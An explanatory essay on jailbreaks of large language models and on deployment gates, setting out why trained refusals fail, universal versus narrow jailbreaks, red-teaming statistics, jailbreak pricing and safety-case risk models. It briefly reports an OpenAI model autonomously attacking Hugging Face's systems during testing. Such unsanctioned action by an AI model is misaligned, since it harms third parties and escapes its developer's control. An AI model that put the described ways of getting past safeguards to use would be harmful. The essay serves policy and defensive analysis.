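# Should AI developers hold back more capable models until jailbreaks are solved?

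## What a jailbreak is and what the question asks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, the measures its developer uses to stop people from using the model's harmful abilities. Users have found and shared jailbreaks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, since these chatbots first appeared. Jailbreaks can do more harm as models become more capable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because the companies could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says that its June 2026 model, Claude Mythos 5, finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most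 skilled human experts.

No developer can promise that its safeguards will hold. In June 2026, after a jailbreak report led the US government to force Anthropic's newest models offline, the company conceded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably "not currently possible for any model provider". Some people conclude that developers should hold back more capable models until jailbreaks are solved. Whether that is sensible depends on what "solved" means and what a developer would hold back.

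### Why trained refusals fail

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, and it picks up knowledge of virology, chemistry and programming in the process. Safety training comes later and rewards the model for declining harmful requests, but it doesn't remove that knowledge. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading AI developers, describes current safety training as changing "surface-level behaviors without altering underlying model capabilities". Excluding dangerous material from pretraining is hard, because the pathogen data that could help an attacker also helps vaccine designers, and because a model can sometimes piece together a harmful method from harmless parts.

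A model that refuses a harmful request still has the ability to answer it, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer instead of refusing. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offers two explanations for why such prompts exist. The first is "competing objectives". Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can put these aims in conflict so that the model is less likely to refuse than to answer. The second is "mismatched generalization". Pretraining covers far more kinds of input than safety training does, so the model can competently handle some kinds of input on which developers never trained it to refuse.

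Wei and colleagues tested both ideas by building attacks from them. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the prompts they evaluated against leading models, including all 32 requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). When they changed the feature of a prompt that, according to their theory, made an attack work, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. The percentages are out of date, since they describe models from early 2023. The explanation is less dated because it concerns how developers train models, not a bug in any one of them. It also gave them reason to doubt that larger models alone would fix the problem, because the conflict between objectives would remain and a larger model might learn even more that safety training has not covered.

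*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) later located the weakness more precisely. It reports, from work on the openly available Gemma and Llama-2 models, that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens (words or fragments of words) of an answer. After those tokens, the model continues much as it would have without the training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats this shallowness as a known trait of current models. Its defence trains a model to assess a request before answering, which spreads the effect of the training across the whole assessment. The shallowness therefore seems to come from particular training methods and may not be permanent.

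### Universal jailbreaks, narrow jailbreaks and other failures

Jailbreaks differ enormously in how much they help an attacker. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably gets past safeguards on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and draws out detailed, specific harmful information. The attacker they worry about most is a non-expert who wants a chemical or biological weapon, and each part of the definition matches something that person needs. The technique has to be reliable because a non-expert can't check the answers. It has to work on most questions because making a weapon takes many steps, and it has to draw out specific details because general knowledge isn't enough. A technique that meets all three conditions in effect gives the attacker a model with no safeguards, and therefore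 the full uplift, meaning whatever the model adds to what the attacker could do alone.

A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour and little else. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds a milder category, the minor jailbreak. Anthropic sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a margin of safety, and a minor jailbreak unblocks only requests within that margin.

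The borders between these grades are not sharp. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of the misuse domains tested, whereas Sharma and colleagues write "vast majority" without giving a figure. Developers also have an interest in using the milder label. Shortly after Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's newest model, launched in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. People who disagree about whether jailbreaks are "solved" may therefore be disagreeing about which ones count.

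Three other failures often come up alongside jailbreaks, and better resistance to jailbreaks would do little or nothing about two of them. The most closely related is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in outside material that looks innocent, such as a web page, and a model that reads the material may follow them. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) treats prompt injection as an extension of jailbreaking. The relevant difference is that the user carries out a jailbreak but is usually the victim of a prompt injection.

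Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is different from jailbreaking because the thief doesn't need clever prompts. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, points out in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that attackers who can change the weights directly can remove any guardrails. Models can also misbehave when nobody has asked them to, as in a July 2026 incident that involved no jailbreaker. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems, and OpenAI disclosed days later that its own models had carried it out during internal testing.

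### The layers of safeguards

Since any single safeguard can fail, developers stack several, a strategy they call defence in depth. The Frontier Model Forum and Anthropic divide the stack slightly differently, but between them they describe these layers:

- Data filtering removes dangerous material from the training text so that the model learns less of it.
- Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests.
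- Classifiers are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block those they judge harmful, if necessary halfway through a sentence.
- Access controls determine who may use a model and which of its abilities they get.
- Monitoring after the fact searches stored conversations for patterns of misuse, which is why Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days.
- Support for outside defenders, such as warnings and tools for governments and companies, limits the damage from attacks that get through everything else.

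Stacking defences is appealing because their failure rates multiply if they fail independently. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, an explainer from the US policy group ARI, gives the example of five layers that each stop 90% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, the chance that an attack passes all five is 0.1 to the fifth power, or one in 100,000. But the layers may not fail independently. A request that disguises its purpose well enough to get past refusal training may well get past a classifier for the same reason, and ARI itself mentions research that aimed an attack specifically at layered defences. The real chance for any given system could be far higher than the multiplication suggests, which is why developers also test the whole stack by attacking it at once.

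### Biological weapons and cyberattacks

The debate centers on two kinds of misuse: help with biological or chemical weapons and help with cyberattacks. An argument that works for one often applies poorly to the other.

Cyber and biological harms differ in how far anyone can undo them. The owner of a computer system can usually close a hole once it is known, so dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks tends to become less useful over time. In a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw from December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have rated as severe, but the same jailbreak today would score zero for added capability because every scanner now detects the flaw. A method for making a pathogen does not lose its usefulness in the same way, and nobody can recall a pathogen after its release. Cyberattacks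 can also cause irreversible harm, though, since an attack on a hospital or a power grid can kill people.

Strict blocks also hinder defenders more in cybersecurity than in biology. Searching a program for flaws is daily work for both the people who protect it and the people who attack it. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report by Bengio and colleagues found that it is difficult to restrict harmful cyber uses without slowing defensive work. Harmless and harmful requests overlap in biology too, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes changes that let through many harmless requests the company's classifier had been blocking. But a vaccine researcher rarely needs detailed help with producing a weapon, while a security tester may legitimately need a working attack.

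The evidence is also stronger for cyber operations than for biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues cite company analyses that found criminals and state-linked groups already using AI in cyber operations. According to Inside Privacy's summary of the same report, there is substantial uncertainty about how much the models raise the real-world risk of biological weapons, given the practical obstacles to making them.

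Which jailbreaks matter most depends on the kind of misuse. Someone with no training who wants to make a weapon needs help at many steps, so the main fear is a universal jailbreak. In cybersecurity one answer can be enough, so assessors using Anthropic's scale can raise the rating of a narrow or unreliable technique if it has exposed a new critical flaw in widely used software.

### Five things a developer could hold back

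"Holding back a model" can mean stopping its training, its internal use, its release to vetted users, its general release, or the publication of its weights. Jailbreaks matter much more for some of these than for others.

The earliest stage at which a developer can hold back a model is training. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes both decisions to the need to strengthen monitoring, alignment and security in its own research environments. Customers can't use a model that is still in training, so their jailbreaks would be a weak reason to stop at this point unless we assume that whatever a company trains will eventually reach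 the public.

A company can also train a model and restrict it to some or all of its staff. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had an internal model apparently more powerful than Mythos and did not plan to release it, while development in general continued at full pace. For a model kept internal, the main dangers are theft, a rogue employee and the model's own misbehaviour.

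Release to vetted users, or trusted access, gives selected people capabilities that the developer blocks for everyone else. Anthropic's two June models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, share one underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work, and released Fable 5 to the public with the strictest classifiers it had used. Resistance to jailbreaks matters most in general release, because anyone with an account can try to break the safeguards as often as they like until someone notices.

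An open-weight model is one whose weights have been published. Anyone can download it, and its developer can neither monitor nor withdraw it. Users can also alter it directly, so a high score for resisting clever prompts is little evidence that it is safe. Its safety depends on whether its safeguards survive tampering, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found that developers generally do not report this in their documentation.

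Even careful news coverage can easily miss these distinctions. In November 2026, CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described a six-week delay to a model's release. A TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) instead described a delay of at least six weeks to the pretraining of the next model, and Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) also described a training delay. The six-week delay most likely applied to training. Anthropic had separately paused some general releases until its misuse classifiers improved, and had limited internal use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

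In the essay behind those reports, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours one gate and rejects another. He writes that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable", because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he thinks the benefits are great and safe development is possible. Yet he defends the pause in general releases, arguing that the classifiers had not reached the standard that more capable models require. These positions are consistent because a weak classifier endangers the public only once the public can use the model, and a company can keep training and testing while it builds a better classifier. He also accepts short delays to training for the sake of security. But he could not accept a ban on training "until jailbreaks are solved" if solving them means perfect resistance,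 because his company suspects that nobody can currently achieve it, in which case the ban would have no foreseeable end.

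## What "robust enough" could mean

A deployment gate is a rule that a developer may not release a model until a stated condition holds. If the condition concerns jailbreak robustness, somebody has to be able to check it, but company policies can be vague about how much is enough. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's policy ruled out deploying a model with high-risk capabilities until the risks were "sufficiently minimized", according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve such policies. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI governance research group GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective.

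A gate could set at least five different conditions, and the same system can meet some and fail others. As an example, a fictional company wants to sell access to a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. The company has trained the model to refuse such requests, added classifiers and set up monitoring. Its red team spent 1,000 hours and $50,000 attacking the whole system and found several narrow jailbreaks but no universal one. All the company's figures and the limits in the table are also fictional.

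| Standard | Condition for release | Result for the imagined system |
|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak exists | No prompt gets past the safeguards | Fails: the red team found narrow jailbreaks |
| No universal jailbreak found | 1,000 hours of red-teaming turn up none | Passes |
| Cost of breaking the safeguards | Finding a universal jailbreak costs more than $100,000 | Fails: the company has evidence only up to $50,000 |
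| Residual risk | With safeguards in place, the model adds fewer than 0.05 expected catastrophes a year | Passes, at 0.02 |
| Marginal risk | The release adds fewer than 0.01 expected catastrophes a year to the risk from other models and tools | Passes at 0.002 if a rival's similar model counts as available already; fails at 0.02 if it doesn't |

### Why nobody can certify that no jailbreak exists

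Under the strictest standard, a model fails if even one prompt jailbreaks it, however little that prompt helps an attacker. Davies reports that his team at the UK AI Security Institute has jailbroken every frontier system it has tested, though with growing effort, so this standard would have blocked the release of all of them.

Proving that a system passes would be harder still, because testers can try only some of a practically endless number of prompts. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that tests of AI systems give lower bounds. If testers get a model to do something, it can do at least that much, but someone else may get more out of it with a method the testers never tried. Likewise, testers who jailbreak a model prove that its safeguards are at least that weak, but if they fail, they have shown only that their methods didn't work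 in the time they had.

### What a fixed red-teaming effort can prove

A run of failed jailbreak attempts can put an upper limit on the success rate if every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p) to the power n. If p were 1%, 300 failures in a row would happen only about 5% of the time, so a tester who sees 300 failures and no successes can say with 95% confidence that p is below 1%. In general, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3/n, so showing that the success rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

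This limit applies to further attempts of the same kind, drawn at random from the same pool. But real attackers see what the system blocked, change their approach and keep whatever works, so their hundredth attempt may be far more likely to succeed than their first. Even if the rate stayed at 1%, someone who tried 300 times would have a 95% chance of getting through at least once. If that one success is a universal jailbreak, the attacker can reuse the technique or publish it.

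The number n can also mislead, because ten variations on one idea are closer to one attempt than to ten. Large tests also use an automatic grader to judge whether each answer was harmful. In the validation sample for *AI Security Leaderboard*, the grader missed 58 of the 246 answers that human reviewers counted as real jailbreaks, or about 24%. If a grader misses successes at that rate, 300 apparently failed attempts support a limit of about 1.3% instead of 1%. Attackers who adapt make a much larger difference than this correction.

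*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) measures this difference for two simple defences on a small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B. One reminds the model of its safety obligations, and the other, called spotlighting, tells it to treat part of its prompt as data, not instructions. On 300 fixed prompts, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the reminder and 7.0% against spotlighting, a gap that chance could easily explain. When the attacker adapted, the rates were 16.3% for the reminder and 31.3% for spotlighting. A developer who had seen only the fixed test could reasonably have chosen spotlighting, which the adaptive attacker beat about twice as often. The paper suggests that an attacker can argue a model out of treating text as data, but has less to argue with when the defence is a plain statement of duty.

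Other researchers have found larger gaps. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes a guard that kept a fixed attack's success rate near zero but failed in roughly one episode in three once the attacker adapted. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have near-zero attack success rates, and its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. These were research defences, in some cases on small models, so the percentages may not apply to the layered systems that large companies run. But those systems probably share the cause of the gap, which is that attackers learn about a defence with every attempt, while the defence stays the same until someone updates it.

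A red-teaming result is more informative if the testers could adapt their attacks and had every advantage a real attacker would have. The Frontier Model Forum reports that many developers give their testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have, for example by letting them send more requests. If testers with those advantages fail, an attacker with fewer will probably fail too, given similar effort.

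But the public can put in far more effort than a red team. If a model has ten million users and one in 10,000 of them spends an hour trying to break it, they match the imagined company's 1,000 hours. By passing its gate, the company has shown only that a universal jailbreak is hard to find with 1,000 hours of work.

### Putting a price on a jailbreak

A gate could instead require that breaking the safeguards take more than a set amount of money or time. This standard accepts that someone can break them, so the protection it gives depends on who has the money or time to do so.

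*AI Security Leaderboard* shows how testers can estimate such a price. FAR.AI, the organisation behind it, assembled 1,500 combinations of known jailbreak techniques, 1,000 at random and 500 with an experienced red-teamer's help. It screened each combination on a few harmful requests and tested the promising ones on more. The price of a universal jailbreak is roughly the cost of one attempt, multiplied by the number of attempts needed to check one combination and the number of combinations an attacker would try before finding one that works. FAR.AI also corrects for near-duplicates, since ten versions of one trick count as a single weakness.

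Two of the models resisted every combination. With no successes, the formula would give an infinite price, so FAR.AI used the rule of three again and entered about three, the largest number of successes that is plausible when a test finds none. This gave a minimum of $14,200 for each kind of misuse. FAR.AI is 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least that much, if a universal jailbreak exists. The figure assumes an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools and follows its method, and the tests excluded attacks that adapt to their target. FAR.AI warns that meeting its minimum standard "does not guarantee a secure model".

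Whether $14,200 is a lot depends on who is paying. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) define the novice they are worried about as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Some people who fit that description could afford $14,200.

A deeper problem with any price of this kind is that only the first person has to pay it. Once somebody posts a universal jailbreak online, everyone else can get it for almost nothing. A sensible gate would have to account for the cheapest way of obtaining a jailbreak, including buying or copying one. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper watches for this and buys jailbreaks on the black market if their price falls to what a novice might pay.

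The imagined company fails the price standard because its red team stopped at $50,000, so it has no evidence about what an attacker with $100,000 could do. The true price of a jailbreak might be $60,000 or $6 million. The company could pay for more testing, but the testing costs more as the price it wants to prove rises.

### The misuse safety case

Red-teaming measures how hard the safeguards are to break, but not how much harm would follow if they broke. A safety case can connect the two. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses a British military standard's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. If a model lacks the dangerous ability, the developer can argue that jailbreaks don't matter because they would unlock nothing harmful. If the model has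 the ability, as the imagined company's does, the argument has to depend on the safeguards.

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps for building such an argument:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the safeguards, including the measures that keep them effective over time.
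3. Gather evidence that they are sufficient, and have outsiders produce or assess some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify release.

The last step is hard without a number to compare the evidence with. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues that thresholds on measured safeguard performance would make release decisions more transparent. It offers the paper by Clymer and colleagues, which the institute helped to write, as one way to do this.

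The paper's main claim is that the AI assistant doesn't raise the risk of large-scale harm above a threshold T. Three claims support it. The first is that the assistant can raise the risk above T only by helping novices along one known route to harm. The second is that the risk on that route stays below T as long as the safeguards and response procedures are in place. The third is that they will stay in place. Most of the argument supports the claim about the safeguards.

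To support it, experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to know. Red-teamers then try to get useful answers from the protected system, in any order they like. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as an answer from the same model without safeguards. Each red-teamer's results form a curve showing how many requests they got through after a given number of hours. When a red-teamer would have lost their account, the developer adds a time penalty instead of banning them, since a ban would interrupt the test. The penalty is based on a separate test of how long it takes to get around a ban.

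The developer feeds these curves into what the paper calls an uplift model. The expected damage per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful attempt, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The developer estimates R with the protected assistant available and again without the assistant. The difference is the risk the assistant adds.

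In this model, safeguards lower the risk by slowing attackers down. Suppose a novice needs answers to 100 requests and can use ten a week, so the work takes ten weeks without safeguards. (These figures are also invented.) If the red-team curves show that getting the same answers past the safeguards takes another 30 weeks, the novice needs 40 weeks to reach the same chance of success, and anyone who gives up sooner never reaches it.

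Clymer and colleagues also simulated a sudden failure, in which a universal jailbreak appears while the assistant is in use and makes its safeguards worthless. In their example, the risk rose quickly after the jailbreak appeared but still took three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that could repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would have acted in time. A novice may need months to complete an attempt, which gives the developer time to respond. This standard is more forgiving than the others because a system can pass even if its safeguards will one day fail completely, provided that the developer notices and responds quickly enough.

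That margin disappears if the harm is fast. The paper leaves open what to do about threats that need only a few requests or a few days, which could include a cyberattack. The three months also come from example settings that the authors chose. They call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters and say that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can set each parameter cautiously. At several points the only evidence in the sample safety case is "expert assessment". A safety case of this kind lets other people see and dispute the judgements behind it, but it does not replace those judgements with measurements.

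### A residual-risk calculation

A simpler calculation shows what a limit on residual risk involves. It leaves out time and treats each safeguard as letting a certain share of attackers through. For the imagined company, suppose that

- 1,000 people a year would try to use the model for a catastrophic attack,
- 2% of them can break the safeguards,
- monitoring fails to detect 10% of those who do, and
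- the model's help raises each undetected attacker's chance of success by one percentage point.

The expected number of additional catastrophes a year is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.02, or one every 50 years on average, which is below the company's limit of 0.05. This doesn't show that the limit itself is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) includes setting such criteria among the steps where frontier AI poses unresolved problems.

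If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak that anyone can use, the share who can break the safeguards rises from 2% to 100%, and the expected number becomes 1,000 × 1 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 1 a year, 50 times as high. Monitoring is then the only protection left, and without it the number would be 10.

How long the jailbreak works matters a great deal. If the company closes it after a month, the year has one month at a rate of 1 and eleven at 0.02, which averages about 0.10. That exceeds the limit, although the company's ordinary years don't. The company therefore has to estimate how likely such a month is. By this arithmetic, it can stay within its limit on average only if the chance in any given year is below about 37%. This calculation probably overstates the risk somewhat, because an attacker who needs several months of help gains less from a one-month opening.

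According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers and researchers use calculations like this to see which factor affects the result most. Here it is the share who can break the safeguards (2%). One person who finds a new way to break them could change that share overnight.

### When the multiplication misleads

Multiplying the four numbers is correct only if each one describes the people left after the previous step. The 10% has to be the share of *successful jailbreakers* whom monitoring misses, and the one percentage point has to be the gain for those who also go undetected. Developers may not have figures for such small groups. If they use averages for all attackers instead, they assume that skill at breaking safeguards is unrelated to skill at hiding or at carrying out an attack.

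That assumption is probably false, and the error can be large. Suppose the 20 people who can break the safeguards are also unusually capable, so that monitoring misses half of them and the model raises their chance of success by ten percentage points. The expected number of catastrophes is then 20 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1 a year. The averages across all 1,000 attackers could still be a 10% miss rate and a one-percentage-point increase, because 20 people have little effect on them. A developer who multiplied those averages would get 0.02 a year and underestimate the risk by a factor of 50.

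Safeguards can fail together too. If a published jailbreak also gets past monitoring, the expected number goes from 0.02 straight to 10, skipping the intermediate figure of 1. Attackers' successes are also linked to one another. A 2% success rate could mean that about 20 people get through every year, or that nobody gets through in 49 years out of 50 and everybody does in the other. The long-run average is the same, but in the second case a developer might wrongly conclude after several quiet years that its safeguards were excellent.

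The number of attackers may not stay at 1,000 either, because a published jailbreak might attract people who would otherwise not have tried. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates three ways AI can help attackers: it can raise their chance of success, let them launch more attacks, and let them take on better-defended or more valuable targets. The simple calculation covers only the chance of success.

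The added chance of success is the hardest number to obtain, because a high score on a virology test can't simply be converted into a figure like "one percentage point". An attack with a biological weapon has many stages, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that the hardest stage limits the chance of completing all of them. According to the paper, the current limits are physical work and practical skills that people don't learn from text. A model that gives much better answers at the information stage may therefore add very little risk until something makes the later stages easier. The same answers would then be much more dangerous.

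Uncertainty about that figure also raises the expected risk. Suppose the company's experts think the model adds either 0.1 or 10 percentage points, with equal probability. The average is about 5 points, which gives 0.10 expected catastrophes and puts the company over its limit. One point may look like a fair compromise, since it is ten times the low figure and a tenth of the high one, but it gives only 0.02. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) deals with this by collecting ranges from experts instead of single values and running many simulations with numbers drawn from those ranges. The output is a spread of possible risks, so a gate that uses it would have to specify whether the average must be below the limit or, say, 95% of the simulations.

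### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The calculation above includes everything the model's help adds to an attacker's chances. If attackers can already get similar help elsewhere, withholding this model prevents less harm than the calculation suggests. A marginal-risk standard counts only the risk the model adds beyond what attackers could already do with that other help.

Suppose a rival's model with poor safeguards already raises an attacker's chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, compared with one point for the new model. If two people a year break the new model's safeguards and escape detection, each gains an extra 0.1 points, so the release adds 2 × 0.001 = 0.002 expected catastrophes, well below the limit of 0.01. If the baseline is instead a world without such AI models, the same release with identical safeguards adds 0.02 and exceeds the limit.

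*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says that marginal risk is usually the better measure when AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, but that it is often unclear which AI systems belong in the baseline. Even the uplift model of Clymer and colleagues, which subtracts the risk in a world without "the AI assistant", leaves the developer to decide which other assistants exist in that world.

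The choice matters more with every release. If each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points over the previous one, each can pass, even though ten releases raise it by a full point. When making this comparison, companies might also count models they expect their competitors to release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to do the same.

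## How well safeguards hold today

The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Some took minutes to find and others most of a working day. Other testers have found differences at least as large in the cost and success rate of attacks, so a single verdict on current safeguards would be misleading.

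### Attack times at the UK AI Security Institute

The institute's staff act as attackers and record how much expert time they need to find a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak counts only if it produces answers about as accurate as those a similarly capable model would give without safeguards.

The report compares how well two leading models, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, resisted requests for help with biological misuse. The team needed only ten minutes to get past the first model's safeguards, because a publicly known jailbreak worked. The second model took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and the team had to invent a new technique. The institute expects a novice to need far longer.

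That is real progress, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" and says attackers develop more sophisticated methods whenever defenders improve. Safeguards that took the 2025 team seven hours to break may therefore be stronger than ones that would have taken the 2024 team seven hours.

The time needed to jailbreak a model also varies widely, even among models of the same age. In December 2025, Davies reported that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different developers, some took around 30 minutes and others around five hours. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

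In 2026, the institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it could not verify that OpenAI's final fix worked, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Jailbreaking the older model for requests outside biology took only ten minutes, so developers may have extended strong protection beyond biology. The comparison is loose, though, because both the models and the requests were different.

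### Why more capable models are not much harder to jailbreak

In a public competition that the UK AI Security Institute ran with the AI security company Gray Swan, models' robustness to attack was only weakly related to their capability. Participants attacked many models, and the institute compared each model's robustness with its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). This gives little reason to expect jailbreaks to become rarer as models improve, even though a more capable model ought to be better at recognising a trick.

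An R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, so the more capable models tended to be slightly more robust. GPQA is also a crude measure of capability. But the effect of capability was far smaller than the 40-fold difference between the two models in the institute's own tests.

OpenAI's results for its own models are similar. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models released in July, reports tests of the models' trained refusals without the classifiers and other safeguards that normally surround them. The flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did about as well as GPT-5.5 against difficult jailbreaks spread over several messages. It responded safely 94.3% of the time to requests related to severe biological misuse, slightly less than GPT-5.5's 95.8%. Although the trained refusals did not improve on these tests, OpenAI describes the new models as a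 meaningful step up in cyber capability. It strengthened the surrounding safeguards instead, and says Sol's block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those of earlier models.

If a developer neglects those outer layers, a more capable model can be easier to attack. The UK AI Security Institute gives the example of a model understanding a disguised request that the weaker model monitoring the conversation misses.

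### Anthropic's classifiers from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations against a written list of what is and isn't allowed, have been through several large trials. In the first, which Sharma and colleagues described in early 2025, red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model answer ten prohibited questions, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. But this prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a more lenient version. In automated tests, the new version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points.

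Anthropic then invited the public to attack this version for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got through all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak. Participants in the first trial had found no universal jailbreak in a similar number of hours, although the system had changed in between.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reported strong protection against universal jailbreaks after more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming. The system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, while its 2025 predecessor had refused several times as much.

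By May 2026, however, Anthropic's own researchers had shown that a strong attacker could get past the classifiers the company was using. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks with 25 harmful biology prompts on the three Claude models that had this protection. One of the jailbreaks came from Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that Davies and colleagues had published earlier that year. It got 92% to 100% of the prompts past the classifier, depending on the model. A few others also often got through, but most rarely did.

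The classifiers therefore stopped most known jailbreaks but failed against the best one. The sample was small, at 25 prompts, and the test measured only whether the classifier blocked an exchange. It did not cover later detection or account bans. Zhu and colleagues think a well-resourced adversary could carry out the attack. A novice would probably have to get the finished jailbreak from someone else.

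### FAR.AI's price comparison

The tests at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute are hard to compare across companies, because the attackers and requests differ and the institute often leaves the models unnamed. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on named models. In July 2026 it tried its 1,500 combinations of known techniques on the flagship models of four companies, using requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. *AI Security Leaderboard* gives these results:

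| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations | Average spending per jailbreak found | Estimated cost of finding one, outside biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |
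| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |

The two cost columns are calculated differently. FAR.AI's headline figures, $58 and $278, are its spending on random combinations divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The last column uses the price formula described earlier, for an attacker who needs only one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost of a universal jailbreak for cyber requests on Grok 4.5 at only $24, whereas the formula gives $206. Almost any attacker could afford either amount, and the models ranked the same under all the assumptions FAR.AI tried.

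On Grok 4.5, 77% of the combinations guided by an experienced red-teamer were universal jailbreaks for at least one kind of misuse, compared with about 6% of the random ones. The red-teamer did not tailor these combinations to any particular model, and many of the ingredients came from public forums and code repositories.

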